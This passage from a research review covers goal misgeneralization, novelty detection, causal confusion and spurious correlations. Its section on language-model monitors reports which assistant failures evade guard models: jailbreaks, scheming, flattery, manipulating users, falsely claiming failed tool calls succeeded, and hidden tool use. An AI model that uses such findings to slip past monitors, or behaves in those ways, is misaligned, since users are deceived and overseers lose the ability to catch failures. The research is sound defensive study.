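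Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports the results of a follow-up by Czempin, Plaut and others (2026). In this version, the expert keeps control for the rest of the episode once the agent asks for help, because the researchers are most interested in high-stakes uses where a human should take over. The random baseline also changed, and now decides at the start of each level whether to hand the whole level to the expert.

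Neither Deep SVDD nor an ensemble method beat this baseline. Two simple rules did best. Under MaxProb, the agent asks for help when the probability of its most likely action falls below a threshold. Under Heuristic, it asks with a fixed probability at every time step. Plaut describes this as the agent asking because it has worked on the task for a while without solving it, although the rule doesn't track how long the agent has been working.

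It behaves like a clock because failed runs last longer. Suppose the agent has a 0.5% chance of asking at each step. If the coin lies on its route and it finishes in 60 steps, the chance that it asks at least once is $1 - 0.995^{60}$, or 26%. If it misses the coin and stands at the wall until the 1,000-step limit, the chance is 99.3%. The requests therefore concentrate in the levels where the agent has gone wrong, even though nothing has detected the coin.

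Apart from the handover, Heuristic is the same rule as the random baseline in the first study, so the two studies agree about it. They disagree about MaxProb, which did worse than random requests in 2024. The handover may well explain the difference. In the first study, an agent that asked for help late, when it was already standing at the wall, got one expert action at a time. In the follow-up, the expert takes over only the last part of the run and can walk back for the coin. The average returns on Plaut's chart also range only from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, which leaves the methods little room to differ.

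Plaut points out that Heuristic works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. He suggests changing the game so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal. An agent that waits for a long stretch without success, or for a detector that first reacts at the wall, would then usually ask for help too late. He and his co-authors suspect that the established methods fail because moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than novelty detection research usually covers.

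### Choosing which features count

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better networks and more elaborate scores won't solve the problem, because the usual scores don't measure whether an input comes from a new distribution. The experiments use image classifiers, where one can measure separately how much accuracy a detector loses because the network lacks a useful feature and how much it loses because useless features obscure the useful ones.

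A simple calculation reproduces the second kind of loss. Suppose a network has 400 features, independent and normal after rescaling, and novel inputs differ from familiar ones by five standard deviations in a single direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of familiar inputs averages 400, with a standard deviation of about 28, and the novelty raises that average by only 25. The detector then ranks a random novel input above a random familiar one about 73% of the time. (This percentage is the AUROC, the usual measure of a detector's performance, and guessing gives 50%.) If the detector used only 32 directions, including the right one, the standard deviation would fall to 8 while the novelty still added 25, and the AUROC would rise to about 95%. But if the detector had dropped the direction containing the novelty, the AUROC would be 50%.

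Li and colleagues found the same pattern in four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the features of familiar and novel images together. They kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that made Mahalanobis distance work best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two networks that were vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between Mahalanobis distance and their estimate of the best any method could do with those features.

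The choice of directions didn't carry over from one shift to another. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for one set of novel images improved detection of that set but worsened it for photographs of textures and for iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals. Two more refined methods, which try to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar images, improved detection negligibly or made it worse in the transformers.

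Choosing the right directions for a learned proxy would therefore require some knowledge of it, such as a suspicion that the coin's position matters.

The network may also lack the useful feature. Li and colleagues trained a classifier that told airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because the training task didn't require it to separate them. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537. The weak agent in CoinRun may be similar, since its training never required it to separate the coin from the end of the level.

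To estimate this loss, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, which gave it more information than any real detector has. They attributed the remaining error to the features themselves. Larger networks had more useful features, but the improvement with size was slow. Even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5% short of the maximum AUROC on the hardest set of novel images.

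Output uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate novelty, because a classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image and confident about a novel one. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the classifier is rightly uncertain which label to give. Detectors could separate these photographs from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident in labelling pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as in labelling ordinary photographs.

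Li and colleagues extend the argument to methods that estimate uncertainty about a model's parameters. With enough training data, that uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even though novel inputs still exist. The argument is weaker for goal misgeneralization because it depends on the assumption that more data would eventually single out one model, and no number of ordinary CoinRun levels can show whether the goal is the coin or the wall.

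### Harmless changes of appearance

Research on novelty detection distinguishes two kinds of shift. A semantic shift introduces new classes, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. A covariate shift changes how the images look but not their correct labels, as when photographs become noisy or are replaced by cartoons. A benign shift, such as a new background colour, is closer to a covariate shift. If a test set mixes the two kinds, a detector can appear to recognise new classes when it has only responded to a change in image style.

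Li and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD as their hard set of novel images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) designed it to separate new classes from changes of appearance more cleanly. Li and colleagues set detectors to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many novel ones also got through. With the largest probability as the score, a small network (ResNet-18) let through 83% of ImageNet-OOD and 71% of the texture photographs, and the very large model let through 56% and 48%. Both did worse on ImageNet-OOD, where appearance gave them less help, which fits the suspicion that some of the detectors' success elsewhere comes from appearance. It doesn't prove it, because the texture photographs also differ from ImageNet in what they show.

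Sensitivity to appearance conflicts with what designers usually want from the system itself. A medical classifier should work on images from a new hospital, so engineers choose architectures and training data that keep its output the same under such changes. A monitor that measures novelty from that output therefore relies on a signal the engineers have tried to remove. Training the classifier to be more sensitive to novelty can make it less accurate. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain on a collection of unusual images, improved the detection of new classes on most of their benchmarks but cut accuracy by more than 10% on images with a changed appearance. A monitor with its own network, such as Deep SVDD on raw images, avoids this conflict but still cannot distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

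The moved coin fits neither category well, because it changes only the position of one familiar object relative to the others. Progress on either kind of benchmark is therefore only loosely related to detecting a decoupled proxy.

### Novelty detection for language models

Monitors for language models involve the same trade-off between missing failures and flagging harmless novelty. The usual monitor is a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates whether the assistant's behaviour is unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) test whether novelty detectors can catch failures that the guard model's training didn't cover. Commercial guard models have already trained on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that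 excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested them on those seven. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

To combine a guard model with a novelty detector, they add the two scores:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

They choose the largest weight $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce detection of familiar failures, so the choice uses no information about the unfamiliar ones. The alarm threshold is the score that only 1% of familiar, safe conversations exceed. The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's own features, and the perplexity detector uses a language model tuned on safe conversations. The results below are for monitors built on the open model Gemma 2 9B.

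| Share of conversations flagged | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
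| False claims about software tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of software tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the above | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Adding both detectors raised average recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, from 38.8% to 45.7% across familiar and unfamiliar failures. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

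Feng and colleagues argue that adding the detectors is more efficient than using a larger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a monitor with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors reached 36.7%, slightly more than a guard model with 32 billion parameters and no detector (36.0%). But the two detectors together added only 0.4 percentage points with the biggest Gemma model, which the researchers suspect they hadn't trained well.

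They also tried an ensemble of five guard models, using the highest score. The models were supposed to disagree about unfamiliar conversations, so that at least one would flag them. Average recall fell slightly, to 37.1%, because the models' outputs were highly correlated and the ensemble behaved much like a single model.

The false claims about software tools are the closest case to a decoupled proxy. In the training conversations, every tool call succeeded, and the labels marked those conversations as safe. The guard model seems to have learned that conversations with tool calls are safe. In the test conversations, a tool call returns an error and the assistant tells the user it worked. The guard model caught 0.6% of these cases, and adding both detectors raised that to 0.7%.

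Perplexity misses these failures because it is averaged over the whole conversation, and only a few tokens are unusual. If five tokens in a conversation of 500 were each three times as surprising as normal, the average surprise would rise by just 2%. Flattery is easier to detect because it runs through the entire response. The Mahalanobis detector misses the same failures because it depends on the guard model's features, and Feng and colleagues note that a network can collapse distinctions that didn't matter in training. In their largest Qwen model, the familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Mahalanobis distance gave the largest relative improvement on failures far from this line, but for tools and insecure code that improvement started from almost nothing.

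The Swahili conversations test for the opposite error, flagging a harmless change. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations from the familiar test set, so only the language was new. The guard model flagged none of them, and adding perplexity alone raised the rate to 10.9%. With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged 98.4% of the harmless translations but 2.7% of the false claims about tools, much like a detector that flags the new background colour and misses the moved coin.

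Feng and colleagues expected false alarms of this kind. They argue that developers can check the alarms and add harmless conversations to the detector's training data so that similar ones no longer count as novel. They also argue that the remaining false alarms may be worth accepting if the monitor catches catastrophic failures. They tested the first point by adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data. The false alarm rate on Swahili dropped from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. They didn't repeat the test for the monitor that also uses perplexity.

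The practical effect of this trade-off depends on how common harmless novelty is. Suppose that among a million conversations, 100 are unsafe and 10,000 are harmless but in Swahili. At the average recall rates, the guard model catches 39 of the unsafe ones, and adding Mahalanobis distance raises this to 45. Either way, there are about 9,900 false alarms on familiar conversations. Adding the distance produces another 9,840 false alarms before the correction, or 760 after it. Checking 760 more conversations to catch six more unsafe ones might be worthwhile for a failure as serious as a stolen weapon design, but probably not for flattery.

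However, one language is a narrow test of benign shift. Swahili changes every sentence in the same way, so 20 examples represent the rest well, and these came from the same translated data as the test. New topics, document formats and software tools appear one at a time and are less alike, and someone has to examine the alarms for each. Treating a shift as harmless also makes the detector less sensitive to everything that resembles it. MOOD contains no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so the unchanged recall of 44.8% doesn't show whether the corrected detector would still flag one.

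## What do studies of causal confusion show about finding the proxy?

Research on causal confusion tries to identify which features matter, which novelty detectors don't do. A learner is causally confused when it relies on a correlate of the right action or reward instead of the cause. In simple environments, a few dozen well-chosen tests have been enough to separate causes from correlates, and similar tests could show which correlation to monitor. But someone must first list the candidate features, and the tests only work in situations where relying on different candidates would lead to different behaviour.

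### Why extra input can make a policy worse

The standard example comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two neural networks that learn to drive from the same demonstrations. One is given images that show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks match the recordings closely, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

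The light predicts braking so well because braking lasts for many frames. Suppose the driver starts or stops braking in only 2% of frames. A network that brakes whenever the light is already on matches the driver in the other 98%, including in recordings it didn't train on. Once the network is driving, though, its actions control the light. If the light is off at the start, the network never brakes, so the light never comes on. The correlation between the light and the correct action breaks down because the network has replaced the driver, even though the road and traffic are the same.

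A network trained without the dashboard in its input has to predict braking from something else, such as a pedestrian in the road. Extra input can therefore worsen performance in deployment, because it gives the network an easier way to fit the recordings.

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that provides some evidence of this in a near-photorealistic driving simulator. Networks that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings than networks that didn't, but they covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38 on average, with a wide spread).

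De Haan and colleagues then created the problem deliberately in five simple environments: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the expert's previous action to the observations, either as a number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policies with the extra information predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower in play, so a designer who compared the two kinds only on recordings would have deployed the worse one.

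### Why recordings don't reveal the cause

Causal discovery algorithms try to find the cause from the recordings alone, using tests of statistical independence. In imitation learning, a feature of the current state should count as a cause of the expert's action if it still carries information about that action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this test on MountainCar, measuring the information in bits.

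| Feature | Information about the expert's action | The same, given the previous state and action |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (not a cause) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

In the first column, the previous action looks like a better candidate than one of the true causes. In the second column, the information almost disappears for all three, so the algorithm would classify none of them as a cause. The test fails because MountainCar's physics is deterministic. The previous state and action completely determine the current state, so the current state adds no information. The researchers point out that at least part of the state is determined this way in many realistic tasks.

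De Haan and colleagues therefore turn to interventions. An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. Someone who switches the brake light on by hand will see that the driver doesn't brake in response. In the notation of causal inference, the recordings provide $p(A \mid X)$, the distribution of the expert's actions $A$ in the states $X$ that happened to occur. But the designers need $p(A \mid do(X))$, the distribution of the expert's actions when someone sets the state. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that correctly predicts the expert's response to every intervention must also have the right set of causes.

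### Choosing the causes by experiment

Their method starts from an observation made up of $n$ separate features. A candidate causal graph $G$ is a list of $n$ zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature that it treats as a cause of the expert's action. There are $2^n$ such graphs, about a billion for 30 features, so training a network for each one is impractical. The researchers train a single network for all of them:

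$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\, G]).$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets every feature that $G$ excludes to zero. The network, with parameters $\phi$, also receives $G$ itself, which distinguishes an excluded feature from one whose value really is zero. During training, the researchers draw $G$ at random, and the network learns to copy the expert as well as it can from the remaining features. The trained network contains a policy for every graph, including one that relies on the brake light and one that ignores it.

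The next step is to choose among these policies, and there are two ways to do it. One uses expert queries. The researchers run a mixture of the policies, collect the states it reaches, and score each state by how much the policies disagree there:

$$D(X) = \mathbb{E}_G\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_G(X),\, \pi_{\rm mix}(X))\big].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\pi_{\rm mix}$ is the mixture. They ask the expert for the right action in the highest-scoring states, then look for the graph whose policy best matches the answers.

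The other way uses trial runs instead of an expert. The researchers run one graph's policy for a whole episode and record its total reward, then repeat this with other graphs, favouring those that share features with the successful ones.

Trying a billion graphs one at a time would take too long in either case, so the researchers assume that each feature adds to or subtracts from a graph's score independently of the others. They can then use linear regression to estimate 30 weights, one per feature, instead of a billion scores.

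With trial runs, the method performed nearly as well as policies without the misleading input after tens of episodes in both MountainCar and Hopper, and the researchers confirmed that it had selected the true causes. GAIL, an imitation method in which the learner also practises in the environment, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. With expert queries, the method quickly recovered some of the lost performance, but not all of it. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about states the learner gets into, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

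The Atari results were more mixed. Trial runs restored performance to its level without the added symbol in Pong and UpNDown, and improved it in Enduro. Expert queries didn't help in these games, and the researchers suspect this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

### What the method assumes about the features

The method assumes that the list of features includes the causes, and that each feature is either a cause or a nuisance. Images don't come as lists of this kind, so for the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues trained an encoder, a network that compresses each image into 30 or 50 numbers from which a second network can redraw it. The training favors numbers that vary independently, so that each ideally describes a separate aspect of the scene. This worked in Pong, where the selected numbers described the ball and paddles and the rejected ones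 described the added symbol.

To see how much it matters that the features are separate, the researchers mixed MountainCar's three features so that each new number combined all three. After 20 expert queries, the average reward was −165 with the mixed features and −140 with the separate ones. After 30 trial runs, it was −145 with the mixed features and −137 with the separate ones.

The encoder would probably have a harder time in CoinRun. The coin and the end wall always appear together in training, so a single number is enough to locate both, and blanking it would hide both. De Haan and colleagues trained their encoders on random play as well as expert play, which helps when the expert's habits create the correlation. It wouldn't help in ordinary CoinRun levels, because random play never moves the coin away from the wall.

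### From a cause to a correlation worth watching

This method identifies what the expert responds to, which is the intended half of the pair to monitor. Designers can find the other half, the proxy, by intervening on the trained system. For example, they can edit the brake light into an image and see whether the network brakes. Langosco and colleagues did something similar in CoinRun when they moved the coin and then made the wall permeable.

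Such tests can be efficient. Suppose a system relies on exactly one of 1,000 candidate features, and the designers can scramble any group of features in a simulator. Each time they scramble half of the remaining candidates and check whether the behaviour changes, they rule out half of them, so ten tests would find the feature. A monitor could then watch a single pair of features and ignore harmless changes elsewhere. Ten is optimistic because real systems often rely on several cues at once, and scrambling 500 features may leave the system unable to do its task.

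Designers who can create situations in which the candidates differ could train the system on them instead of testing it, which worked well in CoinRun. But training requires a correct reward or expert action in each new situation. Testing only requires seeing whether the system's behaviour changes, so designers can do it even where nobody can say what the right action would be. They may also be unable to retrain a system that someone else supplied.

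### When the learned reward contains the proxy

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but causal confusion can also occur a step earlier, when a system learns the reward itself. In preference-based reward learning, people compare pairs of recorded runs, and a network learns a reward function $r$ that explains their choices. The usual model gives the probability that someone prefers run $B$ to run $A$ as

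$$P(A \prec B) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}},$$

where $r(A)$ is the sum of the rewards over the whole run. An agent then trains on the learned reward.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers generated 52,326 comparisons per task from a known true reward, so they could check the trained agents' performance against it.

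The observations already contained nuisance features, so the researchers didn't have to add any. In Reacher, these were the joint angles and speeds and the target's coordinates, since the true reward depends only on the distance between tip and target and on the force used. In Feeding, they included the robot's joint angles and the position and orientation of the person's head.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
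|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents did learn, since they scored higher on the learned reward than agents trained on the true reward (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher).

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the recorded runs, joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. The agent then reached speeds far beyond those in the recordings, where even a small weight produced a large score. The agent's own training broke the correlation by pushing it into states where the correlation no longer held, without any change to the environment. Anyone looking for the proxy by ranking features by their correlation with the reward would probably have put joint speed near the bottom.

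Removing nuisance features greatly improved performance in Reacher, almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was a cause. The true reward depends on how far the spoon is from the mouth, in any direction. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached from the front, so the network learned to reward a low signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The agent therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head. A method that sorts features into causes and nuisances can't catch this mistake, because the spoon's distance from the mouth is a cause.

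The Itch Scratching task shows that the list also has to contain the right kind of features. A successful scratch requires contact, movement and limited force together. The observations contained all the necessary measurements, but more data, larger networks and the removal of nuisance features didn't produce a successful policy. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added a feature that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the spot.

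High accuracy on held-out comparisons did not guarantee a good reward. Some learned rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. In Feeding, adding noise to the preferences brought the learned reward closer to the true one on the recorded runs (a distance of 0.136, against 0.165 without noise). A check on those runs would therefore have favoured the reward learned with noise, even though it was further from the true reward in the situations that the trained agents reached (0.164 against 0.130).

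Two general remedies that Tien and colleagues tried also failed. The first was a penalty for departing from the recorded data, which made performance worse. They measured the departure with a network that they trained beforehand and didn't update, and the agent appears to have exploited the network's errors. Laidlaw and colleagues later had success with a penalty of this type. The second remedy was to collect new comparisons in 50 rounds, each adding 10 runs by the current policy. The agents still did badly, even though the learned reward remained accurate on test comparisons.

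### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

More selective questions may do better. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks to study reward confusion, their term for causal confusion in a learned reward. In three of them, the agent walks to a goal while holding a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Agents in the recorded runs usually stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success. In the other three, a position or a colour goes with the goal in most training environments. For example, the key the agent has to fetch is usually yellow.

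The researchers' method, IMPEC, uses a reward network with a probability distribution over its weights, so they can sample several reward functions that are all plausible given the comparisons so far. IMPEC selects the recorded run whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward function, and people compare it with runs in a sorted list to find its place. If people prefer run $A$ to run $B$ and run $B$ to run $C$, the method infers that they prefer $A$ to $C$, so each placement yields more comparisons than people have to make.

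Each method could use up to 300 comparisons in the four easier tasks and 600 in the two harder ones. In a task with lava on the way to the goal, the average return rose from 8.70 with ordinary reward learning to 17.65 with IMPEC. But the averages come from only five runs per method, and the improvement had a p-value below 0.05 in just one of the six tasks.

A comparison with 25 runs per method gives a similar picture.

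| Method | Failed runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learning | 6 |
| Selecting informative comparisons, without a sorted list | 6 |
| Sorted list, with runs selected at random | 4 |
| IMPEC | 2 |

The difference between six failures and two has a p-value of 0.082, so it could easily be chance. The more reliable finding may be that extra comparisons help, whichever method collects them. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary learning became about as consistent as IMPEC when it had 1,500 comparisons, five times as many as IMPEC had.

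IMPEC collects comparisons only between runs that have already been recorded. It can distinguish calm water from the goal only if one occurs without the other in some of those runs, for example because the agent stopped in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues kept some runs with low returns but limited them to 10% of the data, to imitate settings where failures have serious consequences. If the water had been calm at the goal and nowhere else in every recorded run, both explanations would have ranked the runs in the same order, and no number of comparisons could have shown which was right.

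### Asking people which features matter

People who demonstrate a task usually know why they act as they do, and in *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) try to collect those reasons along with the demonstrations. In their main example, a robot arm learns to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. The movements alone don't show whether the robot should reach for the cup or for the place next to the bowl. With CIVIL, the teacher attaches a physical marker to the cup and gives a spoken explanation such as "pick up the cup". The method uses these cues to filter the camera images and trains the robot's policy on the features that remain. After training, the robot doesn't need the markers or explanations.

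Dai and colleagues report that robots trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with other current methods, especially in new situations. The extra input also reduced total teaching time because the robots needed fewer demonstrations.

The teacher only has to identify the cup and doesn't need to have noticed that the bowl could mislead the robot. A monitor given this information could compare the cup with each other feature instead of testing every pair. The approach is less promising for goals such as giving honest advice, which involve no object to mark.

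### Predicting the proxy from the training history

Brown and Young tried to use only an agent's training history to predict which cue it would follow. They expanded their set of maze agents to 298, including some trained with a second object that brought no reward, and gave every agent the same choices between pairs of objects.

Their model describes an object by a vector $\varphi$ with ten entries, one for each of four colours and six shapes, and gives it the value

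$$v(\varphi) = \varphi \cdot S w.$$

The ten numbers in $w$ represent what a particular agent has come to value. The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents and describes how readily the network learns each feature and how learning one feature affects the value of others. The predicted probability that the agent goes for object $a$ when object $b$ is also present is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v(a)}}{e^{v(a)} + e^{v(b)} + 1},$$

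where the 1 in the denominator allows for reaching neither object. To simulate training on a goal object $g$, the model changes $w$ until the value of that object reaches a fixed level $1/\tau$. If no other object was present, the result is

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \varphi_g \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^\top \varphi_g \rVert^2}\, S^\top \varphi_g,$$

where $w_0$ is the starting value. A second stage of training repeats the step from wherever the first stage ended. The researchers estimated $S$, $\tau$ and the initial $w_0$, 57 numbers in all, from the choices the agents made.

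With these estimates, the formula predicts that an agent trained on red crosses and offered a blue cross and a red ring will choose the cross 58% of the time, the ring 9% and neither 33%. So the cue to watch would be shape, and the real agent did strongly prefer crosses to red objects. For an agent trained on red diamonds, the formula predicts a near tie, with 33% for a blue diamond and 25% for a red ring. But the real agent strongly preferred red objects overall and only weakly preferred diamonds. The cue can therefore change with the training object, and the formula doesn't always identify it.

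Across all agents, the model picked the preferred object in 87.7% of pairings with a clear preference, compared with 50% expected by chance. Excluding episodes in which an agent reached neither object lowers the figure to 79.0%, possibly because small differences then count as clear preferences more often.

These percentages are for the agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model. For held-out training histories, they report only the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better. It was 0.153, hardly worse than the 0.151 for the fitted agents, so the percentages would probably be fairly similar. The divergence is 0.368 for a model that gives all three outcomes equal probability, and 0.092 for one that assigns every agent its own score for every object, based on that agent's actual choices. The predictions therefore achieve about 78% of the improvement over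 equal probabilities that knowing each agent's preferences would bring.

Testing an agent directly still gives better information. Scores based on three quarters of an agent's own choices predicted its preference in 89.7% of the remaining pairings. A monitor that relied on the training history instead would probably predict the wrong choice in about one clear case in five.

The model did carry over to longer training histories. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it scored 0.185 on agents with two stages, better than the 0.378 for equal probabilities. So designers might be able to test simple agents and use the results to predict which cues agents will follow after more complicated training. They would still have to list the features and watch agents choose between objects that put those features in conflict, but they wouldn't have to run those tests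 on the agents they deploy.

The experiments cover only one network architecture in one kind of maze, with one training run per agent, so a different architecture would probably need its own estimate of $S$. The list of features includes only colours and shapes, so the model would have no value for the CoinRun agent's habit of moving right.

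## Can spurious-correlation methods find the proxy automatically?

Methods for untangling causal confusion need a list of candidate features. Research on spurious correlations aims to produce that list automatically, mostly for classifiers. This can work when the training data contain counterexamples, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong answer. Without counterexamples, nobody can tell from the data alone which feature is the proxy, so a person or a language model has to supply that knowledge.

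### Learning from a classifier's mistakes

Most methods from before 2025 start with a classifier's mistakes, because a classifier that relies on a spurious feature should misclassify examples where that feature doesn't match the label. The usual test case is Waterbirds, which *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes as 4,795 photographs of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird.

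In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a standard classifier on these pictures. They also collected the training pictures that a briefly trained classifier got wrong (the error set).

| Group | Training pictures | Standard classifier's test accuracy | Pictures in the error set (estimated from published rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% | 4 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% | 69 |
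| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% | 49 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% | 136 |

A classifier that looked only at the background would correctly classify about 95% of the training pictures. The standard classifier can therefore average 97.3% accuracy even though it performs poorly on the two groups where the background doesn't match the bird.

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses the error set $E$ to train a second classifier. It minimises

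$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(x,y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(x,y),$$

where $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss on picture $x$ with label $y$, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight the mistakes get. The first classifier has to stop training early, because a network that trains for long enough memorises the exceptions too and leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well.

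The results depend heavily on group labels, which record the background as well as the bird.

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Validation set | 72.6% |
| JTT | Validation set | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, which trains directly on the worst group's loss | Training and validation sets | 91.4% |
| JTT, tuned for average accuracy | Nowhere | 62.5% |

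The researchers chose settings such as $\lambda$ and the length of training on a separate, smaller validation set. JTT still reached 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation pictures, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. The labelling takes little effort, but someone has to suspect the background before labelling it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether such methods can work without any group labels.

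The error set is also a rough guide to the proxy. On Waterbirds, it included 87.5% of the worst group (its recall), but only 19.1% of its pictures belonged to that group (its precision). On three other datasets, recall ranged from 67.1% to 96.9% and precision from 2.2% to 9.4%. Landbirds on water are counterexamples too, and the two groups together make up about 46% of the Waterbirds error set. But over half of the set shows waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds are rare in the training set. Someone who looked through the error set might well conclude that the classifier has trouble with waterbirds and never think of the background.

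Environment inference, which Creager and colleagues published in the same year, also starts from a standard classifier's mistakes. It uses them to divide the training data into artificial environments, then trains a second model to rely only on features that relate to the label the same way in every environment.

Clustering methods look for coherent groups of examples on which a classifier does badly. GEORGE, by Sohoni and colleagues, clusters the features that a standard classifier computes, then trains a new classifier to do well on the worst cluster. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, point out that such clusters are identified only by number, so a person still has to work out what their members share. Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, represents pictures and text in a common space, so it can describe a group of errors in words.

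Both approaches fail if the proxy and the target always coincide. If someone removed the 240 mismatched pictures from Waterbirds, a classifier could label every remaining picture correctly using only the background or only the bird. Any mistakes would come from blurry pictures or rare species, and the classifier would not do badly on any group because of its background. Ordinary CoinRun levels have the same problem. Adding a few levels with moved coins would supply counterexamples, but in the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, training on a small share of such levels largely fixed the problem anyway.

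### Why counterexamples may not be enough

Even many counterexamples don't always show which feature is spurious. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove this in *ZIN* with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a label $Y$, where each is either 0 or 1 and both labels are equally common.

| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only $X_1$ | 11.25% |
| Only $X_2$ | 21.25% |
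| Neither | 3.75% |

The two features disagree in almost a third of the examples. But two different processes could have produced exactly this dataset, each by pooling equal amounts of data from two environments.

| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the label | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
| How often $X_1$ matches the label, in each environment | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% |
| How often $X_2$ matches the label, in each environment | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% |

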